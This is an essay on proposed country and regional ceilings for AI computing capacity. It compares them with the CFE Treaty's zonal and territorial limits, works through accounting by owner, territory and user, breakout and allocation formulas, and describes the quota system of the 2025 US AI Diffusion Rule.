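# Limits on AI computing capacity by country and region

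## Ceilings by place, and what counts as a country's compute

Limits on AI computing capacity by country and region are a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence. Companies and governments train and run AI models on specialised chips, which they install by the tens of thousands in data centres. The computing capacity of these chips is usually called *compute*. The amount a developer has strongly affects how capable a model it can build and how many copies it can run, so people who want to restrain AI development often propose capping it. A cap could apply to what each state or company owns, or to the capacity in a particular place. A *territorial ceiling* would limit all the capacity in one country, whoever owns it, and a *regional ceiling* would do the same for a group of countries or a zone. Either is a *sub-ceiling* if it sits inside a larger overall cap.

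No international agreement caps compute today, and talks between the United States and China have not produced one. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments that promise further exchanges and a channel for AI incidents. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

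For a worked-out scheme that limited military hardware by where it stood, one has to go back to the end of the Cold War.

### What the CFE Treaty limited

Twenty-two states, the members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It entered into force two years later and covered the land between the Atlantic and the Urals, so Soviet equipment moved east of the Urals fell outside it. The treaty's text (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1993) allowed each alliance 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No single state could hold more than about a third of the total for both sides, which for tanks meant 13,300. The treaty defined equipment by its physical characteristics.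 A tracked vehicle counted as a battle tank if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and carried a fully rotating gun of at least 75 millimetres, and a howitzer counted as artillery if its calibre was at least 100 millimetres.

Totals of this kind would not have dealt with the drafters' main fear, which was surprise attack. The preamble commits the parties to eliminating the capability for it "as a matter of high priority". An army that has massed its armour next to a border can attack before the other side has mobilised. If the same tanks are a thousand kilometres back, they first have to come forward by rail and road, which takes time and is hard to hide. Two alliances with equal totals could therefore still have strong reason to fear a surprise attack, depending on where they stationed their tanks.

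So the treaty added limits by zone, each nested inside the next. In the smallest, made up of Germany, the Benelux countries, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, each alliance could keep no more than 7,500 tanks in active units. A wider zone added Britain, France, Denmark and Italy on one side and the western Soviet military districts on the other, and its limit was 10,300 active tanks, including those in the central zone. A third zone added Spain, Portugal and the districts around Moscow and the Volga, with a limit of 11,800. The limit for the whole area was 16,500. The US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) as *Article III*, states that the nesting was meant "to prevent destabilizing force concentrations". It doesn't discuss borders as such, but the central zone straddled the line along which the two alliances had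 faced each other for forty years, and the treaty's preamble mentions surprise attack, which suggests that the concern included forces massed near that line.

Any later scheme that sets a ceiling on one zone faces the question of where the rest will go, which the 1990 treaty addressed for every zone inside its boundary. An alliance that left room unused at the centre could fill it further out, but it could not use spare room further out to put more tanks at the centre. The Soviet Union had insisted on this rule because it was pulling its forces out of Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and wanted somewhere to count them. The drafters also set a separate limit of 4,700 active tanks per alliance on the northern and southern edges of the area. Without that limit, according to the FAS text, an alliance could in theory have gathered everything it owned there.

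It is harder to say how much the limits achieved by themselves. According to *CFE Treaty*, an entry at Encyclopedia.com, their most pronounced effect was to cut the size and forward deployment of Soviet forces, while NATO forces changed little. This outcome, according to the entry, would have been inconceivable had the Cold War not been nearly over. A retreat that had already begun helped the treaty, and a compute agreement between two states that are both still building capacity would not have that help.

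The alliance totals cover all five categories, but the zonal limits in Articles IV and V apply only to ground equipment (tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery). An alliance could base its combat aircraft and attack helicopters anywhere in the area. According to the US analysis, "their inherent mobility" would have made limits by place extremely difficult to implement and verify. A squadron can leave a zone in the morning and return by evening, so a count of the aircraft in that zone would reveal little about where they could fight.

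### Counting the same tank twice

After the Warsaw Pact collapsed, the alliance totals made little sense. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999 but on paper still had to coordinate their equipment limits with Russia, a requirement that the White House's *Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1999) called outdated. In November 1999 the parties, by then thirty, signed an adapted treaty in Istanbul that dropped the two blocs and the nested zones. Each state instead received a national ceiling on the equipment it owned anywhere in the treaty area. Each state with territory in the area also received a territorial ceiling on all the equipment there, including that of foreign forces. Parts of Russia and Ukraine had their own lower limits within the country's total, which were sub-ceilings in the strict sense.

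The adapted treaty thus counted each tank twice, once toward its owner's limit and once toward the limit for the country where it stood. If the United States had stationed 500 tanks in Germany, they would have counted toward the 1,812 that the United States could own in the treaty area and the 4,704 that could stand in Germany, but not toward the 3,444 that Germany itself could own. The country tables in the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (OSCE, 1999) set Luxembourg's limits at zero tanks owned and 143 on its territory.

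The gap between a country's two figures was, in effect, the amount of foreign equipment it could host. The tables add up to room for 2,532 foreign tanks in seven countries (Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Spain and France) if each filled its own national ceiling. The United States and Canada, which have no territory in the area, could own 1,889 tanks there. Everywhere else the two figures for tanks were equal. Poland, with 1,730 on both lists, could permanently host a foreign tank only by keeping one fewer of its own. Any foreign equipment also needed the host's explicit consent in advance. A state could raise a ceiling only if another state lowered the matching one by at least as much, but lowering a ceiling did not give any other state the right to raise its own.

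Aircraft remained exempt from territorial ceilings. Only the table of national ceilings has columns for combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The United States was allowed 784 combat aircraft, which counted toward its national ceiling but not toward the ceiling of any territory where they were based.

The adapted treaty never came into force, because it required ratification by all thirty signatories and only four ratified it. The zonal limits of 1990 bound states from the mid-1990s until Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, after which the NATO members suspended theirs. States therefore have some practical experience with limits on ground equipment by zone. The combination of national and territorial ceilings has never been tried, although thirty governments agreed on a detailed design for it.

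### Chips, data centres and the units for counting them

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, filled with servers that typically hold eight AI chips each. Fast cables connect the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one model. Developers use these sites for *training*, the long computation that produces a model, and for *inference*, running the finished model for users. A campus with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 150 megawatts of electricity, including cooling. It therefore needs a substation, extensive cooling equipment and a grid connection that the local utility has to approve.

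A company that needs computation does not have to own any of this. Cloud providers rent out chips over a network, from a single server by the hour to a whole campus for years. The customer sends in code and data and gets back results or a trained model. *Remote access* is the general term for using chips that someone else holds.

By the mobility test that the CFE drafters applied to aircraft, computing hardware is hard to move, but its use is easy to shift between countries. The hardware is about as hard to relocate as artillery, or harder. Chips can travel by air freight, but in bulk they are of little use until they reach another site with power and cooling ready. The use of the hardware is far more mobile than any aircraft, since a provider can switch a data center campus from a customer on one continent to a customer on another without moving any equipment. A territorial ceiling on compute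 would therefore be fairly easy to define but might still miss what its drafters cared about.

Counting requires a unit. A CFE tank was one tank, whether it was a new American M1 or a Soviet model from the 1950s, and NATO states met much of their obligation by destroying their oldest equipment. Counting chips one by one would invite the same behaviour on a larger scale, because each generation is several times faster than the one before last. US export rules use a measure called *total processing performance* (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

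989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The chip performs about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so multiplying operations by bit length gives the same product. The rules include bit length because a maker could otherwise double a chip's score by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. If the product differs between bit lengths, the rules use the highest. The older A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a TPP of about 5,000.

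A mixed stock of chips can be measured in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would give the same performance. Measured by TPP, an A100 is worth about 0.32 of an H100, so a hall with 100,000 A100s holds about 32,000 H100-equivalents. But TPP leaves out memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but three-quarters more memory, which makes it noticeably better at running large models. AsiaOne reported in November 2026 that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence. Negotiators who wrote a ceiling in H100-equivalents would have to agree on what "equivalent" covers, and the parties' interests would differ depending on which chips they held.

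They would also have to settle which chips to leave out. The CFE's counting rules exempted equipment in manufacture, equipment awaiting export, equipment in transit for up to seven days and equipment used only for research and development, provided that the numbers matched the state's normal practice. The US analysis gives the example of a state that had long kept about 50 tanks for research and then declared 500, which would be a breach. Most of these exemptions could apply to chips without much trouble, but research is such a large part of what AI companies do with their chips that exempting it could leave the cap with little effect. Normal practice would also be a poor guide where stocks grow severalfold in a few years.

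States can also dispute whether a limit applies to equipment held by particular organisations. After signing the treaty, the Soviet Union maintained that tanks in its naval infantry and coastal defence forces did not count, although the tanks themselves were no different. The United States held that all equipment of the listed types counted unless the treaty expressly excluded it, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to follow that reading in future. A compute agreement would face the same argument over chips in military laboratories, intelligence agencies and universities.

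### Five parties to one campus

With tanks, the army that owned the vehicle also crewed it and decided what to do with it. Two counts, by owner and by place, were enough to describe the situation. A data centre can divide these roles among several parties, each from a different country:

- The host country is the state on whose territory the campus stands. It grants the permits and the grid connection, can send in inspectors, and in the last resort can cut the power or seize the site.
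- The operator runs the building and has staff on site. It knows how much electricity the servers draw and often who is logged in to them.
- The chip owner holds title to the hardware. Often this is the operator, but a cloud company may put its own chips in a landlord's building, or an investment fund may buy chips and lease them out.
- The renter decides what the chips compute, and keeps the resulting model.
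- The chip supplier's government licenses exports and can attach conditions that follow the chips abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

Suppose a campus in country B has 100,000 H100-equivalents. A company from country A owns the chips and runs the site, and rents all the capacity to a company from country C. Under a territorial ceiling, this capacity counts only against B's allowance. Under an *owner cap*, which limits what a state or company owns or controls anywhere, it counts against A's. Under a *user limit*, which limits the total capacity a person, company or state may use, including rented capacity, it counts against C's.

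The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Suppose each country has an allowance of 150,000 H100-equivalents and that, apart from the campus, A has 120,000 at home, B has 20,000 and C has 140,000. Local companies own and use all of these. Including the campus, the total is 380,000 whichever rule applies.

| Rule | Charged to A | Charged to B | Charged to C | Over the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
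| Territorial ceiling | 120,000 | 120,000 | 140,000 | Nobody |
| Owner cap | 220,000 | 20,000 | 140,000 | A |
| User limit | 120,000 | 20,000 | 240,000 | C |

The same campus is lawful under the first rule, puts A in breach under the second and puts C in breach under the third. A double count on the 1999 pattern would combine the first two rules, so A would be in breach but nothing would count against C, whose company is training a model on the chips. The CFE drafters did not need the third rule because nobody could drive a tank in Germany from another country. If the chip supplier is in a fourth country, that country's government does not appear in the table, though it may have been able to stop the project at the start by refusing a licence.

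Real arrangements would be more complicated. The company from A might set up a subsidiary in B to hold the chips. If the owner cap goes by place of incorporation, the 100,000 chips count as B's, but if it goes by the *ultimate parent*, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, they still count as A's. The renter from C could also use a subsidiary, or sublet half the campus.

A user limit also has to specify a period of time, which a ceiling on installed hardware mostly doesn't need. If the company from C uses the campus for three months and then leaves, it has 100,000 H100-equivalents during those months but averages 25,000 over the year. Three months on that many chips is enough for a large training run, so a limit on the yearly average would count only a quarter of the capacity used to train the model.

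## The case for ceilings by country and region

Nobody appears to have published a CFE-style proposal for AI compute, with a ceiling for each country or region inside a global cap. Existing plans for AI agreements contain numerical limits, but not by country. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give thresholds. All four would ban training runs above a set number of operations, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. Two would also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The bans on training runs would apply equally everywhere and wouldn't limit how many chips a country or region may hold.

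One of these drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), explains that it would be better to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training, so it limits computation instead. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* sounds closer to the CFE, but its main provision is also a ban on developing systems above a threshold. The usual precedents come from nuclear arms control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals based on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* uses the comparison of START, the treaties that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. The United States did set country quotas for AI chips in January 2025, but through its own export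 rule, which it later rescinded.

The nearest thing to a location-based plan is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, new American data centres might go to Mongolia and new Chinese ones to Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's sites without attacking its homeland. The plan uses location to make retaliation less dangerous, but does not limit how much computing capacity Mongolia or Canada may host. Its worldwide caps depend on privacy. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, describes a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents on consumer services that keep no record of queries, and one of 100 billion on services without that protection.

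The case for territorial ceilings therefore has to draw on people writing about other subjects, some of whom would probably oppose such ceilings.

### What a state can do on its own soil

A government can regulate a building on its territory without permission from other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that international law calls this the territorial principle, and that governments commonly invoke it for data centres. A state can also claim authority over its own companies abroad, under the nationality principle. A cap on each owner's capacity would often have to rely on the nationality principle, and a company could then receive contradictory orders from its home and host governments. A territorial ceiling puts the duty on the government that issues the building permits, which can refuse the next permit if the country has used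 up its allowance.

A data centre's location also tends to be easier to find from public information than its operator. Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They could assign each project to a host country but could not identify an operator for 53% of them (36% when weighted by investment). Inspectors with treaty rights would learn more than researchers working from news articles and announcements, so this advantage shouldn't be given too much weight.

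The same paper stresses that legal authority is not the same as control. American companies operated 48% of the projects by investment value, and several governments may claim jurisdiction over one site. Whether a claim has any effect depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. Governments also face limits at home. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A has a US president rapidly reorganising the country's compute, even though private companies own the data centres, Congress controls legislation and the courts hear property claims. A territorial ceiling would probably need a statute, and a company that had already started building would have a strong incentive to sue.

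Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, make a harsher objection to AI arms control in general. They expect the rule of law to make American companies comply and the Chinese Communist Party to ensure that Chinese companies don't. A territorial ceiling is quite vulnerable to this objection because it relies on each government to police its own territory, so other parties would need some way to check compliance.

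Data centres are at least practical to inspect. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) calls them costly to conceal, and an article in War on the Rocks describes the buildings and their power sources as visible physical infrastructure. An inspector can compare a substation's capacity with the number of chips a state has declared. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, draws on the history of arms-control inspections to suggest continuous remote monitoring, with site visits as a backstop. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of Plan A, about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare. If so, the remaining 1% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would still be 200,000, as much as two large campuses.

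### Seizure and breakout

A host can also take over a site. Brookings is concerned that if US companies come to depend on data centres abroad, host states could use that dependence as leverage in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis, and the cost of relocating would make it hard for the companies to leave. A treaty designer could use the same point to argue for counting foreign-owned chips against the host. If B owns 1 million H100-equivalents and hosts another 5 million that belong to others, a cap on ownership counts only the first million, although B's police could seize all 6 million.

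This matters most for *breakout*, a term from nuclear arms control for leaving or cheating on an agreement and quickly building what it bans. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, summarises one aim of Plan A as a regime in which no state can safely defect by turning a large cluster into a sudden superintelligence project. A government that has decided to break a treaty may also seize foreign-owned chips on its soil. It would then start with roughly all the chips in its territory, which is the quantity a territorial ceiling limits.

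A ceiling would have to be very low, however, to prevent a defector from training a forbidden model at all. Take the most permissive of the published bans, at 10²⁷ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If a million of them could work together on one model at 40% of that speed, the run would take about a month:

10²⁷ ÷ (10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

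Eight million would need less than four days. Under a global cap in the tens of millions, several countries could break the training limit within weeks of deciding to. The ceilings would mainly limit how far ahead of everyone else a defector could get. A defector with 8 million out of 20 million would face 12 million in other countries, but if it had 15 million, the others would have only 5 million and might never catch up.

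### A design with 20 million H100-equivalents

Suppose the parties agree on a global cap of 20 million H100-equivalents and copy the double count of the adapted CFE treaty. Country A has the largest AI industry. Country B has cheap electricity and few AI companies.

| | Owner cap | Territorial ceiling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 8 million | 2 million must go abroad |
| B | 1 million | 3 million | Room for 2 million foreign-owned |
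| All others | 9 million | 9 million | None |
| Total | 20 million | 20 million | |

Country A can use its full allowance only by placing 2 million H100-equivalents abroad. Country B has room for them alongside the 1 million it may own itself. If A puts them there, both countries are exactly at their limits.

Each list prevents outcomes that the other allows. With owner caps alone, A could keep all 10 million at home, or put 5 million in B and bring the total there to 6 million. If there were only territorial ceilings, companies from A could fill their own country's 8 million and then buy most of the capacity everywhere else.

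If A breaks out, it starts with 8 million, and B has to decide what to do with A's other 2 million. If B cuts off A's access to them, A has 40% of the world's capacity instead of the half it could have had without the territorial ceiling. If B sides with A, the two together have 11 million and the ceiling has achieved very little. The design works only if B would be willing to act against A, so the other parties would care a great deal about who hosts the surplus, and might prefer several hosts to one. If B is the one that defects, it can seize A's chips and hold 3 million, which is three times what B may own but only 15% of the world's capacity.

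Because the arrangement has no slack, B has a strong bargaining position. Suppose a company from a third country, C, places 500,000 H100-equivalents in B first. A then has room for only 1.5 million there and has to ask C for the space this frees in C's territory. B could also refuse to host a fifth of A's allowance, or charge a high price for it. Looser totals would weaken B's position, for instance if the territorial ceilings added up to 22 million and the owner caps still added up to 20 million. But the extra room would also let some countries hold more than the strict version allows.

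### Does distance matter?

The CFE Treaty was meant to prevent large offensives and surprise attacks in Europe, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*. Regional limits suited that aim because a tank threatens only the places it can drive to.

Moving a data centre a thousand kilometres back from a border gives the other side almost no extra warning of an attack, because a signal in optical fibre covers that distance in about five milliseconds. Delay matters for some commercial uses, and Brookings notes that companies gain from running finished models near their users. Most of the proposed limits concern training, though, which Brookings says depends far less on location. Once a model exists, its owner can copy the file to another continent. France would be no safer from a German cyberattack if the computers behind it were in Portugal. The risk of surprise attack,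 which was the main argument for limiting tanks by region, is therefore not a reason to limit compute that way.

Defenders of ceilings can reply that location still determines who would end up with the chips. Renters normally control the chips remotely, but in a crisis the host country can send in the police, and whoever holds the building then controls the capacity. On this view, a territorial ceiling limits in advance how much capacity a host could seize.

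I find no good answer to this reply where the host only wants to deny the capacity to someone else, because cutting the power requires no expertise and a foreign renter can do nothing about it from a distance. Using the chips is harder. The host would need engineers who can run a cluster of that size, and the owner may have wiped the software or locked the hardware before losing access. A country with its own AI companies could probably get a seized campus working again, but one that had only provided land and electricity might take much longer. Kill switches could weaken the reply further. Plan A includes switches that would let a rival disable new data centres, and if owners had something similar, a host that seized the site might get only hardware it couldn't use.

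The reply also holds only in a crisis. If a company from C rents a campus in B for three months, trains a dangerous model and takes it home, B has no reason to seize anything until it is too late. A ceiling on B would have limited the size of the campus, but not C's access to it or to similar campuses elsewhere. The argument from seizure therefore gives fairly strong support to ceilings as protection against breakout, particularly for states with a strong AI industry of their own, but little reason to think they would restrain the ordinary use of compute across borders.

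A ceiling for a whole region needs a further justification, since a region usually has no police force to seize anything. It would make sense if one state could gain control of its neighbours' data centres, by force or because their governments tend to follow its lead. It might also make sense because these sites are vulnerable. Brookings reports that Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East in March 2026. If a large part of one party's allowance were in a single region, one war could destroy it and upset the balance the treaty set. Distance matters here because nearby weapons threaten the data centre, which is the opposite of the reason it mattered for tanks.

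### Sharing out the allowances

The parties would also have to agree on the numbers, and the obvious formulas give very different results. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American AI compute at about nine times China's. Suppose the two countries had 10 million H100-equivalents to divide between them:

| Formula | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 million | 5 million |
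| Proportional to present stock | 9 million | 1 million |
| By population | 2 million | 8 million |

The 1990 CFE treaty is a precedent for equal shares. It gave both alliances the same totals, so the side with more equipment had to make the larger cuts. In this example, equal shares would require the United States to give up 4 million, while China could add 4 million. Extending the principle to every state would be odd, because dividing 20 million among the 193 members of the United Nations would give each about 104,000, enough for one campus, whether the country is Tuvalu or India. Dividing by population would avoid that, but the United States would have to give up more than three-quarters of its stock, and the Senate seems very unlikely to ratify such a treaty.

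The remaining option is to base ceilings on present stock, which would require the least change from those who already have chips. It still requires a baseline. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of world AI compute at about 11%, using ownership data from the research group Epoch AI. The estimate that the United States has nine times as much as China can't be measuring the same thing in the same way, because the two countries would then hold 110% of the world's compute. *Compute Forecast* counts in gigawatts, which gives more weight to chips that need more electricity for each operation, so countries with less efficient chips would presumably argue for that unit.

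The bigger difficulty is that dividing capacity in proportion to present stock makes today's ranking permanent. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Their argument is about the pace of development generally, but it applies especially to a ceiling in H100-equivalents, because the ranking would be explicit in an annex to the agreement. Even a constant ratio of compute might not keep the gap in capability constant. According to Parrack, as AI improves, a compute advantage increasingly becomes an advantage in speed and manpower, because more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments.

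Others expect the weaker party to want a deal more. Dodge and Hochberg think China gains from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. An AI 2040 author, replying to the critique, writes that a party that is falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the party in the lead. These views can be reconciled, because a country should welcome a freeze if it expects the gap to widen without one and resist if it expects to catch up. It may also sign in bad faith, as Dodge and Hochberg predict, but then we can't infer from its signature whether it finds the terms acceptable.

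China has some reason to expect to catch up. *Compute Forecast* assumes that its share will rise from 11% to around 15% by 2031. If a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents froze shares at today's levels, China would get 2.2 million, compared with 3 million at its projected 2031 share. The critique of AI 2040 adds that China already leads in producing transformers, power plants and electricity, all of which data centres need, and argues that Beijing is unlikely to see an invasive agreement as necessary. I think Goldstein and Salib are probably right about a permanent freeze. A schedule that brought the shares closer together over ten or fifteen years might stand a better chance, although the United States would have to agree to give up its lead.

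Having two lists gives negotiators a little more to trade. They could set equal territorial ceilings for the United States and China but give American companies a higher owner cap, so that China would rank second on only one list. The burden would fall mostly on the United States, however. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were there as of May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). If the United States had that share of a global stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, it would have about 15 million at home, and a ceiling of 8 million, like A's, would force it to shut down or move about 7 million. China might see little benefit in American chips moving to a third country if American companies kept using them.

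## The US rule of 2025 that set country quotas for AI chips

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a US export regulation better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came closer than any other law to setting country ceilings on compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. US export law also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software, and the rule extended this coverage to advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world. Almost every such chip made outside China depends on American technology, so BIS could in effect decide how many most countries could buy, without other governments' agreement.

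### Three groups of countries

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation, lists the first group, which comprised the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies from these places could install unlimited numbers of chips anywhere within the group. The third group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would normally refuse any licence to send them advanced chips. All other countries were in the second group, which had about 120 members according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

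Each middle-group country had a quota of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. At about 15,800 TPP for an H100, that comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100-equivalents

The quota was cumulative over the three years, so a country that used it up in 2025 could get no more under it until BIS set figures for later years. BIS would normally approve applications within the quota, and its policy was to deny those beyond it. Chips that had arrived before 2025 didn't count. BIS could as much as double the quota, to about 100,000, if a country's government gave the United States suitable assurances.

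The quota was the same for every country in the middle group, so India could buy no more under it than Yemen.

Under a separate allowance for small orders, a buyer outside the third group could receive up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. The allowance applied to the ultimate parent and all its subsidiaries together, so a company could not multiply it by ordering through several of them. The rest of the rule also classified companies by their ultimate parent. The German subsidiary of an Indian company could not use the exemption for the first group, and the near-ban on Chinese buyers covered their subsidiaries in every country.

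### Approved companies and their shares

A company that wanted more chips in the middle group of countries could apply to become a *validated end user*, a buyer that BIS has vetted in advance and that does not need a licence for each shipment. Approval could be national or global, and both kinds required strict security and regular reports on where the chips were.

Companies from anywhere outside the third group could apply for national approval, but each needed a separate approval for each country. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the limit for each company rose to about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 270,000 a year later and 320,000 in 2027. An approved company could therefore hold more than six times its host country's ordinary quota.

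Only companies from the first group could get global approval, which let them build in many countries under one authorisation. Their limits were shares of all the AI computing power that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

- no more than 25% outside the first group, which left at least 75% inside it;
- no more than 7% in any one middle-group country;
- for US companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

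A US company with one million chips of equal performance would have to keep at least 500,000 at home and at least 750,000 in the first group. The chips at home count towards the second figure, so another 250,000 in Japan and Norway would be enough to meet it. The company could then place the remaining 250,000 in the middle group, with at most 70,000 in any one country. It would need at least four countries, because three could hold only 210,000. A Japanese company of the same size would face the 25% and 7% limits but would not have to keep any chips in Japan.

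These limits were shares of a company's worldwide total, so they rose as the company grew. To put 100,000 chips in Malaysia under the 7% limit, a company needed about 1.43 million worldwide, and it could reach that total by building more in Texas. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS expected would take it over the limit. Oracle could have come back under it by building much more elsewhere, without removing any chips from Malaysia.

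The Diffusion Rule limited how many chips US companies could place abroad, but not how many they could bring home. Most of the world's advanced AI clusters were already in the United States, yet the rule required US companies with global approval to keep a minimum share of their compute there and set no maximum. A treaty meant to prevent large concentrations of compute would have to do nearly the opposite. The nested zones of the 1990 CFE Treaty worked in that direction by limiting how much military equipment an alliance could gather at the centre.

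The rule was also partly a user limit. Without a licence, approved companies could not train the most advanced closed models in a middle-group country, or rent out chips in a first-group country for a middle-group company to train one. This restriction covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose developers keep the parameters private. Approved companies could still run finished models for customers in middle-group countries. A company in Brazil might therefore have been able to rent 50,000 chips in Canada to serve its users, but not to train one of the restricted models.

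### Why the quota was not a ceiling

Malaysia could receive more than its quota of 50,000 or 100,000 new H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, because chips going to companies with national or global approval did not count against it. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company called ABC. As long as ABC has no special approval, its licensed chips use up the host country's quota. Once it gains national approval, it has its own allowance, which "will no longer count against the country" quota.

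The same 10,000 chips in a Kuala Lumpur data center could therefore use a fifth of Malaysia's quota or none of it, depending on who owned them. Small orders didn't count toward the quota either. The figures below are for a hypothetical middle-group country at the end of 2027, with modest assumptions about how many companies build there.

| Route | Assumption | H100-equivalents | Counts towards the quota |
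|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | Quota doubled by agreement | 100,000 | Yes |
| National approval | Two companies at the 2027 limit | 640,000 | No |
| Global approval | Three companies with 1 million each, at 7% | 210,000 | No |
| Small orders | 20 buyers, 1,700 a year for three years | 102,000 | No |
| Total | | 1,052,000 | |

Less than a tenth of the new capacity counts toward the country's quota. If another approved company arrived, the total would rise again, and the rule set no upper limit on it. BIS could still have held the total down by refusing approvals, and national approvals for companies from middle-group countries depended on an arrangement between their government and the United States. But Washington would have made those decisions company by company, so a host country and its neighbours would have had no fixed ceiling to look up.

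In the terms of an arms agreement, the Diffusion Rule combined a territorial quota for unapproved buyers with something close to owner caps for approved ones. Unlike the double count of the adapted CFE Treaty, it generally charged a chip to only one of the two. This suited a government that wanted to keep chips out of the wrong hands and didn't much mind how many American companies installed in Malaysia. It would have given little protection against seizure, because a host with a quota of 100,000 could have had a million chips within reach. (BIS seems to have had seizure in mind, since approved companies needed procedures to prevent it.)

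### The case for the rule

According to the rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), US agencies had concluded that advanced AI models might help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and might also support cyberattacks and make mass surveillance easier. The agencies also expected large benefits if vetted companies ran the models under secure conditions. The government therefore wanted chips to spread, but mostly through companies it had checked.

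CSIS adds that the United States could not monitor every data centre in the world, and that quotas would leave fewer spare chips in the middle group that could end up in China. The rule also replaced many case-by-case decisions with published figures, which BIS said would make planning easier for companies. It loosened restrictions in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, where buyers had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip and could now place small orders without one.

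Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, supported the rule in a comment to the government in spring 2025. It wanted easier access for middle-group countries with secure data centres and more money for enforcement. It also asked BIS to lower the threshold for small orders, because it thought smugglers could exploit it. Steptoe, a law firm, cites a 2023 estimate by the Center for a New American Security that smugglers might bring up to 12,500 chips a year into China, though the true figure may have been far higher. Eight front companies with separate owners could have obtained a similar number, 13,600 a year, if each had ordered its 1,700 H100-equivalents. This would have been risky, because they would have had to sign false certificates and BIS would have received copies, but no one would have had to approve the orders beforehand.

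Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the rule, as did most companies that commented on either side. A developer that buys most of its computing capacity in the United States loses little from quotas on Malaysia, while a chipmaker or a cloud company building there can lose a great deal.

### Objections from the middle group

The list of countries caused offence at once. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members and strong supporters of US security policy, were in the middle group, as were Greece, Portugal and Switzerland. Steptoe reports that the rule aggravated allies including Poland and Israel. CSIS suspects that BIS also unofficially tested whether a country's own export controls were strict enough to stop chips from being re-exported. If so, the drafters may have had a sound reason for leaving some allies out of the top group, but it did little to reduce the offence.

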